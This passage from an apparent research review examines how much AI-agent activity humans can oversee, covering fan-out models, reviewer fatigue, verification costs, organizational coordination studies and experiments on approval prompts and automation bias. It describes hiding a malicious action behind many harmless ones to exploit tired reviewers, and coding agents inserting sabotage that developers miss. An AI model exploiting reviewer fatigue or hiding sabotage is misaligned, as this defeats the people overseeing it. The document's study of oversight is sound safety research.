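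*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into how long a robot can manage alone and how long the operator thinks it can. In the study, the two most common models of fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, both overestimated it. The robot's ability to manage alone sets an upper limit on fan-out, and operators fall further below that limit the more they misjudge that ability.

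The formula gives very large fan-outs when robots seldom need help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured one robot on four manipulation tasks. The robot needed 21 seconds of help in 2,472 seconds of work on the task that was easiest to supervise, and 42 seconds in 1,365 on the hardest, which gives fan-outs of about 119 and 34. Nobody ran fleets of these sizes, and the paper warns that average workloads don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long waits can be. For comparison, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots, though on different tasks.

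*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* seems to contradict these results. In its mathematical analysis and simulations, the largest team a person can manage is at least as large as fan-out in every case. The results may be compatible, because they depend on what counts as managing. In the example with ten agents, an eleventh would use some of the person's idle time and raise total output, but every agent would wait longer. The longer wait may be acceptable if a waiting agent merely stops, but not if it is a drone running out of fuel.

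Software agents can do better than the formula in one respect, because they needn't stop while they wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models many agents sharing one person who is only sometimes available. In this model, an agent with a pending question continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also keep searching the records, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer itself. But the formula leaves out the effort of keeping track of the agents. *ParallelPilot* (2026) studied people running several coding agents at once, and all 14 developers reported overhead from coordinating and monitoring them. One felt "like a quarterback across three sessions" and sometimes missed alerts.

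Neglect time also needs a different definition for oversight. A robot that gets stuck visibly stops, but an agent's mistake may not be visible, so neglect time should measure how long the agent can run before it might do serious damage. If that is six minutes for the coding agent above, its fan-out falls from ten to three.

### Fatigue and the escalation rate

The models so far mostly treat a review as equally good whenever it happens. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, instead simulated a reviewer who gets worse as she goes on. Her reliability at the ℓ-th escalation is

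*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action until she has reviewed *C* cases. After that, each further case lowers her chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. If *C* is 25, she reaches that minimum at the 65th case.

Turan labeled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as bad enough to block. He deliberately included many hard cases, such as disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that look alarming. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. A program called the guard sent every action that scored above a threshold to the simulated reviewer and allowed the rest. Turan varied the threshold and counted how many dangerous actions got through, either because the guard allowed them or because the reviewer missed them.

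| Reviewer's capacity *C* | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything did worse than escalating 64–72% in all three cases. Turan says that this follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The curve is also crude because it depends only on the number of cases, so the reviewer never recovers, even if the 125 actions are spread over a month. She also starts out perfect, which no real reviewer does. Only experiments on people can show how detection changes with load.

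Sending the reviewer fewer cases helps only because the guard can identify, at least roughly, which actions are safe. Leaving those out lets her review the dangerous ones while she is fresher. If the guard chose actions at random, full escalation would be best despite her fatigue. Even when exhausted she catches one danger in five, so each extra escalation would still have some chance of catching one. How much to escalate therefore depends on how accurately the guard identifies safe actions as well as on the reviewer's stamina.

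Even the best rate is not good in absolute terms, since a reviewer with a capacity of 25 still lets 42% of the dangerous actions through. This is partly because the set is hard and the guard is weak. The labels are one person's judgment, and three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately when they labeled the same actions.

Under the same assumptions, an attacker can exploit fatigue. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. If the guard escalates 88% of harmless actions, a stream of 50 gives the attack a 40% chance of success. If the guard escalates 26%, the attacker needs more harmless actions. The chance of success stays at zero until there are about 100, but by 250 it reaches the same ceiling of about 80%.

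Some measured evidence also favors selective escalation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which targeted escalation caught about 15% more covert misbehavior than blanket oversight, with 1% of harmless cases wrongly flagged. It notes that the figure comes from one comparison at one setting.

### Capping what enters review

Selective escalation suits an institution that controls the agents, but a patent office or a journal has to deal with whatever outsiders submit. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the volume condition for such institutions as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of submissions, *L* is the reviewer time each requires and *C* is the reviewer time available. He then asks how long the condition can hold if each year the load grows by a constant percentage while hiring adds a constant number of hours.

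If the review load grows by a steady percentage each year and capacity stays fixed, review eventually falls behind, however much spare capacity there was at the start. At 30% growth a year, doubling capacity once delays this by only 2.6 years, and cutting the load by 95% once delays it by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth does more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. Adding reviewers prevents the failure only if capacity grows by at least as large a percentage each year as the load.

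Naito proposes capping reviewers' hours, say at 100 a week, and carrying unfinished work over to the next week. Each submission gets a score from features a program can count, such as the number of claims, pages and references in a patent application. The score multiplies the ratios by which these exceed their usual levels, so an application with twice the median on three equally weighted features scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Ordinary submissions from identified people go straight into the queue. Very long ones, and those beyond a person's allowance, enter it only after the submitter has given up some time, for example through a wait tied to a verified identity. No one has to judge the content to decide what enters the queue.

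The cap keeps reviewers from having to rush, but it doesn't get everything reviewed. Suppose 120 hours of work enter the queue each week under a cap of 100. After a year the backlog is 1,040 hours, more than ten weeks' work. To prevent this, the office has to admit less work. If demand starts at 100 hours a week and doubles every year, the office can admit half of it after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. Naito proves more generally that if demand keeps growing by a constant percentage, either the admitted share falls toward zero or the backlog grows without limit.

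What happens to unreviewed work depends on the institution. A patent application has no effect until an examiner grants it, so delays hurt applicants, including honest ones. A company whose own agents can act without waiting for review would also need to require approval before they act or limit the agents. Naito restricts his proposal to fields where errors do severe harm, no mechanical test can establish correctness, people are accountable for errors and anyone may submit work.

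He also treats it as temporary. In simulations with assumed ranges for the unknown quantities, the design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. In most of the simulations, this advantage disappeared if submitters learned to get around the design within about six years.

### Whether checking has to stay expensive

Naito's result assumes that review capacity can't grow as fast as the load. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give an economic reason for that, based on two costs for each task:

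cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

A complex task is one where the right answer depends on many subtle variables. The feedback delay is the time until it becomes clear whether the result is right, which is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for an investment in a start-up. The delay counts as a burden because the expert remains responsible for any undetected error during that time. Experience reduces this burden because an experienced expert can foresee how things will turn out.

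A company automates a task when an agent costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to verify the result if checking costs less than the verification budget, the most it would pay to check that task. Doubling computing power halves the cost of automation but doesn't change the cost of verification. Hiring a more experienced expert may not lower that cost either. An expert with twice the experience who earns three times as much raises it by 50%.

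Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. If the shares are 70% and 40%, the gap is 30 points. The gap can understate the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply but people can't afford to verify. In this example, if agents can't yet do a quarter of the verifiable tasks cheaply, that share is 40%.

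The prediction that the gap will widen depends heavily on the form of the equations. Computing power appears in the first equation but not the second, and Catalini and colleagues assume both forms instead of estimating them from data. The premise that verification will continue to depend on human time therefore needs to be tested separately.

Programs already do a good deal of checking. An automated test can examine a change in seconds, and more computing power allows more tests. Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution once it becomes measurable, as passing such a test is, so verification is by definition the part that needs people. This definition protects the premise but leaves open how large that part is and how fast it shrinks. They also accept that tools for observing agents can lower the cost to verify.

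Suppose such tools cut the human part of each review from five minutes to thirty seconds. The ten reviewers could then handle 7,200 cases a day, with people still making every decision. By Naito's formula, the growing load would use up this tenfold gain in almost nine years if it grows by 30% a year, but in only 3.3 years if it doubles annually. Human time can therefore still be the eventual limit, even if each review takes much less of it.

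Sampling further weakens the link between the number of actions agents take and the time humans need to review them. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen actions and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. They need about 300 checks whether the agents took 100,000 actions or ten million. But a 1% error rate across 100,000 actions would mean 1,000 bad actions, and the sample would find hardly any of them. Sampling can show whether an agent is reliable enough to keep using, but it won't prevent an individual disastrous payment.

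The other way to save human time is to have AI check AI. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that the researchers call this a "tempting shortcut" because systems that share assumptions can reinforce each other's errors. Kim and colleagues found that language models often give the same wrong answer, which supports this concern. But a checker that shares many of an agent's errors may still catch the others, so the finding doesn't show that automated checks are useless.

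Human verification could also become scarcer. People learn to judge work partly by doing it, and Catalini and colleagues expect companies to automate the junior jobs where people learn this. Murray cites research that found employment fell by around 16% among younger workers in occupations exposed to AI. That finding is consistent with the argument, though it doesn't measure anyone's ability to check work. Reid and colleagues warn that existing overseers may also lose their skills.

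The premise is therefore most convincing for work that no program can test, where mistakes take years to appear and a single one can do serious harm. It is much weaker where quick automated tests exist or an institution mainly needs to know the average error rate.

### Variety and scarce attention

Cases can also be hard to oversee because they differ. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply a principle from cybernetics, the study of control and communication, called Ashby's law of requisite variety. A regulator can keep a system within limits only if its responses are as varied as the disturbances it has to counter. For example, a thermostat that controls only a heater can't do anything about a heat wave. For people overseeing agents, they write the law as

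human variety × gain ≥ agents' variety

The gain comes from tools such as automated triage, summaries and routing that shows people only the exceptions. If reviewers can deal with 50 kinds of situation and the agents produce 2,000, the tools have to reduce the variety by a factor of 40. Telukunta and colleagues require the condition to hold at the peak, because a team that copes on average may fail during an incident. They also warn that easier deployment makes the condition harder to meet, because agents interact and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950.

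The law makes the variety of an agent's actions matter as well as their volume. One policy may cover 100,000 nearly identical refunds, whereas 50 unusual contracts may each need a different expert.

The inequality is hard to use as a test, though, because it isn't clear what counts as one kind of situation. Telukunta and colleagues also state it in terms of entropy, a measure of unpredictability, but that version, as written, is true of any two variables, so it can't show that oversight is inadequate. Their conclusion that unaided human oversight fails mathematically is too strong. People don't need a separate response to every behavior, because a stop button works against many behaviors if somebody presses it in time.

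Attention also depends on who reports to whom. *Horizontal or Vertical?* (Perry, 2026) models a manager who has to estimate something from two workers' reports. Each report is less noisy if she spends longer with the worker, but her meeting time is limited. She can meet both workers herself, or meet one who has already talked to the other and combined their information.

If the workers explain things equally well, the manager always does better to meet both, because an intermediary adds noise that she can't remove. If one explains things much better and the manager is busy enough, she should meet only that worker. The two workers have time to talk to each other at length, which she doesn't, and the better communicator can then give both sets of information their proper weight.

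Perry's model is about people, but it can help answer whether a supervisor should read several agents' reports or one combined summary. It suggests reading the reports directly if the agents run on the same AI model and report equally clearly. A summary makes sense when some reports are much harder to follow than others and the supervisor has little time. Like Galbraith's theory, Perry's model assumes that everyone reports honestly, so it doesn't cover an agent that leaves its own mistakes out of the summary.

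## Studies of slack and lateral relations in human organizations

Researchers have tested Galbraith's theory on manufacturers, hospitals and research laboratories. The theory predicts that organizations with less predictable work will rely more on lateral relations, which let people in different units settle matters without referring them up the hierarchy. It also predicts that organizations do better when their coordination matches their work, and worse when they have too little slack. The evidence is more consistent for coordination than for slack.

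### Integrators in three industries

In the 1960s, Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch compared ten American companies: six in plastics, two in food and two in containers. They interviewed managers and gave them questionnaires about their work and how well their departments cooperated. The plastics companies faced the most uncertainty, because their products and the science behind them kept changing, and the container makers faced the least. Galbraith used Lawrence and Lorsch's figures for one successful company in each industry.

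| Company | Products introduced in the previous ten years | Most elaborate lateral relations | Integrators as a share of managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastics | 35% | An integrating department and permanent teams | 22% |
| Food | 20% | Individual integrators and task forces | 17% |
| Containers | 0% | Direct contact | 0% |

This is the order the theory predicts. Lateral relations can also take up many managers. At the plastics company, 22 of every 100 managers were there to help the other 78 work together, and that figure leaves out the hours those 78 spent in meetings. The container company did well without any integrators, so hiring them would probably have been a waste.

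A company that adopts agents could easily overlook this cost. Suppose an insurer gives claims work to agents and no longer needs 20 of its employees. The agents' decisions then raise so many questions among the claims, legal and fraud departments that the insurer hires eight coordinators. It then saves at most 12 salaries, and fewer if the coordinators are senior.

Three companies are weak evidence that uncertainty caused the difference. Plastics may simply have been profitable enough to pay for more managers. All three companies were successful, so the comparison also can't show that integrators caused their success. Lawrence and Lorsch's wider study does compare stronger and weaker companies in the same industry, and departments generally cooperated better in the stronger ones. But cooperation may also be easier in a company that is already doing well.

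### Emergency units and surgical wards

Hospitals allow a better comparison, because many of them do similar work. Linda Argote (1982) studied 30 hospital emergency units and measured how unpredictable each unit's mix of patients was. Some coordination was programmed, meaning that staff followed rules and plans made in advance. They worked out the rest among themselves as cases came in. In units with a less predictable mix of patients, programmed coordination contributed less to effectiveness and improvised coordination contributed more.

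Argote's result is close to a direct test of Galbraith's claim that rules stop being enough as exceptions multiply. But it's a correlation across 30 units, and well-run units may have had both better results and staff who worked together more easily.

Jody Hoffer Gittell's later research partly contradicts the theory. Nextgov's *Break down walls for better management* (2011) describes her study of surgical units at nine hospitals. She asked staff how well they communicated with other specialties and whether they shared goals and respected each other, then compared the answers with how long patients stayed after surgery, how satisfied they were and how much pain they had. Team meetings and staff who worked across departments improved results, as the theory predicts. But routines also became more useful as uncertainty increased, whereas in Argote's units they became less useful.

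The explanation may be that, in Gittell's analysis, the routines worked by improving communication among the staff, not by replacing it. For example, a care plan might tell a nurse to call the physical therapist on the second day, and the two would then discuss the patient. An automated policy approves or blocks an agent's action without anyone talking, so Gittell's finding is poor support for relying on such policies in unusual cases.

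### Research teams

Research teams have been a popular test case because their tasks range from routine technical service to open-ended science. *Work characteristics and subunit communication structure* (Tushman, 1979) examined how a team's communication relates to the kind of work it does. Daft and Lengel list it among several studies in which groups with more varied tasks processed more information.

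Katz and Tushman (1979), in *Communication Patterns, Project Performance and Task Characteristics*, looked at performance as well as communication, because more communication isn't necessarily useful. They studied 61 projects in one company's laboratory, with 350 scientists and engineers. On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, each person listed everyone they had talked to about work. The response rate was 93%, and 63% of the conversations reported inside the laboratory were reported by both people.

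Katz and Tushman compared two ways for a project to get information from elsewhere. Either all its members talked to outsiders directly, or a few well-connected "gatekeepers" did so and passed on what they learned. They expected direct contact to suit research projects, whose problems are much the same everywhere, and gatekeepers to suit development and technical service, where outsiders may not understand how the company does things. The better method did depend on the task. An institution choosing between a single liaison to its agent developers and direct contact for every reviewer may likewise find that the better choice differs between departments. However, the study covers only one laboratory, and some projects may have attracted more conversation because they were going well.

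Keller (1994), in *Technology Information-Processing Fit and the Performance of R-and-D Project Groups*, reduced that last problem by following 98 groups over time. He measured the gap between each group's information processing and what its work required, and compared it with managers' ratings of project quality at the time and a year later. Ratings were higher both times for groups whose information processing fit how nonroutine their work was.

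Keller's measure of fit records the size of a mismatch but not its direction. If the work calls for a 5 on some scale, groups at 3 and 7 both have a mismatch of two. The result therefore supports matching communication to the work, but it doesn't show whether too much communication is as harmful as too little. Managers may also give higher ratings to groups that keep them well informed.

Keller found no such effect for unanalyzability, the degree to which a task lacks a known procedure. Daft and Lengel advise using meetings when a situation is ambiguous and data systems when facts are missing. A task without a known procedure is close to what they mean by an ambiguous one, so Keller's study should have had a good chance of finding an effect if they were right. One null result doesn't refute them, since a crude measure could have hidden the effect, but their advice has less support than Galbraith's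 simpler claim about the amount of information.

*Intra-Organizational Integration and Innovation* (Lee and Walsh, 2011) notes the counterargument that closer integration limits flexibility, and so may hurt performance in the uncertain conditions where it is supposed to help. A reviewer who needs agreement from three departments before changing an agent's permissions will be slower than one who can decide alone.

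### Slack and innovation

In the best-known study of slack, *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, Nohria and Gulati (1996) surveyed 264 departments of two multinational companies. They measured slack by asking managers how badly output would suffer if their department lost a tenth of its staff time or budget. A department had a lot of slack if its manager expected little damage.

Innovation was highest in departments with a moderate amount of slack, so a graph of innovation against slack is an upside-down U. Nohria and Gulati's explanation is that slack lets people experiment but also weakens discipline, so poor projects survive. In a second article, *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?* (1997), they describe the older dispute behind this. Supporters of slack thought it allowed promising experiments, while opponents thought it reduced the incentive to innovate and encouraged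 wasteful research spending.

The managers' answers are a weak point, because a manager who fears a budget cut has a reason to say it would be a disaster. Other researchers have found that slack helps innovation, hurts it or has no direct effect. *Organizational slack*, which used the accounts of 529 Taiwanese high-tech companies from 1997 to 2005, found the opposite curve, in which companies with low or high slack outperformed those in between in certain circumstances. That study measured financial slack and company performance, so both results can be right, but they can't be used to work out how much spare time a team of reviewers needs.

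Innovation is a poor proxy for the quality of review. A research department can succeed with one good experiment out of ten, but a reviewer who catches nine bad payments out of ten may have missed the one that matters. Too much slack also does a different kind of harm. In Nohria and Gulati's account, it lets weak projects continue, but a reviewer has no projects of her own. With time to spare, she might get bored and stop paying attention, which a survey about innovation can't measure. Slack in review is also often a delay, such as a trading halt on a stock exchange, whereas Nohria and Gulati asked about staff time and money.

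Nursing is a closer comparison, because nurses also have to notice problems in time. *Slack Is Needed to Solve the Shortage of Nurses* (2024) applies Galbraith's theory to hospitals that believe they run efficiently without any slack. It argues that they do have slack but have shifted the burden onto others, such as patients who wait longer for treatment. Nurses also become a buffer if they constantly work under stress to get everything done. The article offers this as an explanation and not as a test, but the same could easily happen to people who review agents' work. If a company allows no delays and hires no extra staff, it may be relying on its reviewers to work through their breaks.

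### The Virtual Design Team

From the late 1980s, Raymond Levitt and colleagues at Stanford University built Galbraith's theory into a computer simulation called the Virtual Design Team, which predicts who on a project will be overloaded. In *Design Your Project Organization as Engineers Design Bridges*, Levitt and Kunz (2002) explain how the simulation works and what happened when they used it.

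The user enters a project's tasks, the people assigned to them, those people's skills, who supervises whom, and which tasks depend on each other. The program gives each simulated worker items of work to process one at a time. Sometimes a worker runs into an exception and asks a supervisor, which adds to the supervisor's workload while the worker waits. Tasks that depend on each other create coordination work, and an error in one may mean redoing part of another. When items arrive faster than someone can process them, a backlog forms.

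If the supervisor takes too long to answer, the worker stops waiting and makes the decision alone. Levitt and Kunz call this delegation by default, and it happens while senior managers assume that someone is answering the questions. In the simulation, it leads to more errors in later work, and these create more exceptions that lengthen the backlog further.

The first real test came in the mid-1990s, when a defense contractor was adapting a Navy missile launcher to carry commercial satellites. The Navy had allowed five to seven years for each new version, but the commercial customers wanted theirs in one. Three months in, the researchers simulated two of the project's five teams. They predicted no trouble for the structures team. But they predicted that three avionics engineers supporting an outside supplier of cable harnesses, the vehicle's wiring bundles, would need about ten times the usual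 coordination effort and would at times fall more than 50 working days behind. This would delay the launch by about four months and put the quality of the harnesses at risk. Adding two engineers and raising the skill level would have reduced both problems at little cost.

The company changed nothing because the method was untested. The vehicle launched four months late, within a few days of the predicted date, and soon went out of control, so the safety officer destroyed it. The company's analysis found that the most likely cause was a cable harness routed too close to a heat source.

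In a second case, a start-up needed a custom chip by the third week of May 1998. Its engineers thought they could finish by the end of May, but a simulation predicted mid-September, because the chip architect would fall up to 18 working days behind on his own work, meetings and questions from subordinates. The team then simulated several remedies. Adding three staff would bring the date forward to early August. Reassigning tasks and hiring more skilled engineers to test the design would bring it to mid-July. Moving decisions further down the hierarchy would save only a few days, and some groups would miss too many of the messages they needed.

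Accepting a slower chip saved the most time, moving the predicted finish from mid-July to the third week of May. This lower performance target was slack in Galbraith's sense, and it did little harm because the device didn't need the faster chip. The team adopted the plan and finished in the second week of May.

These forecasts are impressive, but there are few of them, and the tool's builders chose which ones to describe. The start-up changed its plan, so nobody knows whether the original would have taken until September. The launch forecast was made in advance, but the simulation identified an overloaded group, not the misplaced cable, and a harness can be misplaced for reasons other than overload. *Simulating Project Work Processes and Organizations* (1999) itself treats the launch as initial evidence. Levitt and Kunz add that companies have used the method on more than 100 projects, which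 shows that managers found it worth paying for but not how often it was right.

Levitt and Kunz also limit the method to the kinds of projects an organization has done before, with staff whose goals are reasonably well aligned. *The Virtual Design Team* (Levitt, 2012) similarly describes it as a tool for large, fast-paced projects that are complex but semi-routine. Agents that migrate a company's databases one after another might fit that description, but agents doing novel research or trying to cheat on their evaluation would not.

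### Teams that work fast

Most of these organizations worked over weeks or months. Two studies of much faster teams suggest that people can still coordinate under time pressure, but do so differently. *Coordination in Fast-Response Organizations* (2006) examined a medical trauma center, where staff make quick decisions and a mistake can be catastrophic. In ordinary cases, staff relied on protocols and clear areas of expertise. When something unusual happened, they questioned each other's judgments, stepped into each other's work and sometimes broke the protocol.

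That requires people who are already present and feel free to interrupt. A risk officer alerted to an agent she has never seen before has neither advantage, even if she has more formal authority.

*Observation, Theory, and Simulation of Integrated Concurrent Engineering* (Chachere, Kunz and Levitt, 2004) describes Team-X, a NASA group that designs space missions in short, intensive sessions. It compares the group to a racing car, since a bump that is harmless at 20 miles per hour can be disastrous at 200. Organizers therefore hold a preparatory session to structure the tasks and choose the participants and the variables that matter. Once the work starts, people rely mostly on training and experience. For AI agents, the comparable preparation is to set permissions and decide who can stop what.

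### How far the results apply to agents

The studies agree most on the direction of the effects. Less predictable work requires more coordination, coordination takes up managers' time, and overloaded supervisors cause errors. These findings should also hold for people who oversee agents, since they are much like the people studied, but the sizes of the effects may not.

Huber (1986), in *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval*, written for the US Army, complained that most studies of organization design had small samples, covered too narrow a range of conditions, and looked at organizations only once. Huber was proposing a larger research program, so he had a reason to stress these faults, but many of the studies above have at least one of them. The narrow range matters most when applying these studies to AI agents. If the busiest manager in a sample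 handles twice as many exceptions as the average, the data can't show what happens to a manager who handles 50 times the average.

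## Experiments on people who approve agents' actions

Turan had to assume how a reviewer's ability to detect harmful actions declines as cases pile up. Researchers can measure this decline by showing people harmful actions at known points and counting how many they stop. Most such experiments with AI agents date from 2026, but older research on radar operators, radiologists and baggage screeners helps explain the results.

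### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct test of permission prompts. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

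The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that it allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
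| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a person as a backup to auto mode would have helped very little. Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also got worse at blocking dangerous commands during a session. They blocked about 17% early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

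Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command, which may have made them careless. But people are often more careful when they know someone is evaluating them.

A bigger problem is that the experiment didn't measure how many safe commands the testers or auto mode wrongly blocked. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode clearly doesn't do that, since Anthropic had earlier reported that it wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe actions in real use. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure before testing auto mode on harder cases. But the figure comes from different data than the experiment, and the testers have no equivalent figure.

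In a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

People have also scored low outside Anthropic's study. *ParallelPilot* cites an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

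### Why the decline matters more than the average

The 13.6% average depends on the testers, the commands they saw and how long they worked, so a company with more careful staff would get a different number. The decline matters more for capacity, because it suggests that reviews become less useful as a reviewer gets more prompts.

Suppose a company's agents triple their output, and a reviewer who used to see 30 prompts in a session now sees 90. She might still answer them all on time, and her manager, seeing no queue, would conclude that she has enough capacity. But if she resembles the testers, she would catch only 5% of the dangerous commands in the last 40 prompts. Most of those 40 reviews would be too poor to count toward her capacity.

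The evidence for the decline is weaker than the evidence for the average. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in the late group or how the vendor chose when to make the swap. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 of them, in which case the late group was less careful from the start.

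Even if the decline is real, it could have happened because the testers grew tired or because, after 50 harmless prompts, they expected the next one to be harmless too. A break would help with tiredness but might not change that expectation.

### Vigilance

In the 1940s the psychologist N. H. Mackworth studied attention for the British air force, which needed people to watch radar screens. His subjects watched a clock hand for more than two hours and had to notice its occasional irregular movements. According to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention high for that long without making mistakes. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on this decline in attention.

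Researchers have argued more about what causes the decline in detection. People may become worse at telling targets from everything else, or they may become less willing to report one. *Beyond detection rate* explains that researchers need to measure false alarms as well as the share of targets detected to tell these possibilities apart.

Suppose a reviewer at first blocks 17% of dangerous commands and 3% of safe ones. If she later blocks 5% and 0.5%, by the standard calculation she can still tell them apart as well as before and has only become more inclined to approve. If she later blocks 5% of dangerous commands but still 3% of safe ones, she has lost most of her ability to tell them apart. We can't tell which of these happened in Anthropic's study because it lacks the percentage of safe commands blocked.

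Mackworth's task also differs from approving commands because his signals were so brief that a moment's inattention was enough to miss one, whereas a permission prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it. Approving commands is therefore more like medical screening, where the image remains until the radiologist moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments and screening.

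### Rare targets

People who screen images miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the images showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers in their normal work than in that session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the miss rate in normal work was as high as 30%.

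The effect has replicated well, among professionals as well as students. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found 29 publications with 62 suitable comparisons, and note that making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, can raise miss rates from 10% to 30–40%. They attribute this mainly to people demanding more evidence before they report a target. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

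Feedback can strengthen the effect, because people learn from it how rare the targets are. A developer gets a crude form of this feedback each time she approves a command and nothing bad happens.

A tester in Anthropic's study who had answered 50 harmless prompts had good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. People did much better in a browser game where about 34% of the commands were threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports that across 409,000 decisions in the game, players missed about a third of the threats and also blocked many safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The game isn't an academic study, and its players knew they were looking for threats. Still, tests in which a third or half of the actions are harmful probably overstate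 how well people review actions in ordinary work.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

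| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The system was simulated, so the exact figures may not apply to a real product.

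*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites similar effects in chest radiography and pathology. The size of the effect varies a lot. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect AI feedback lowered accuracy by only 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 among students. Participants gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them. A permission prompt reverses this order, showing the reviewer the agent's proposal before she has thought about what the agent should do.

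### Asking less often

If too many prompts make people careless, sending fewer might help. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

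One group reviewed every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 18.0 | 60% |
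| Model screens first | 10.0 | 54% |
| Own rules | 10.9 | 40% |

People didn't block more actions when they saw fewer prompts, and those who set their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They didn't reliably save time once the time spent setting rules was included, but they felt as much in control as the other participants.

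The result shows that an institution can't assume reviewers will use the time it saves them to check the remaining cases better. It doesn't refute Turan's argument for selective escalation, though. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so cutting them to ten would have relieved little fatigue. The unrequested actions were also milder than deleting a database, and some participants may have wanted the travel insurance the assistant offered to buy.

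Another option is to place checks where they save the most work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated when an agent should pause so that an early mistake doesn't spoil the steps that follow. Among 48 participants, these intermediate checks cut task completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred them. The checks save time because people redo less work, so the method suits mistakes that people can repair.

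### Better displays

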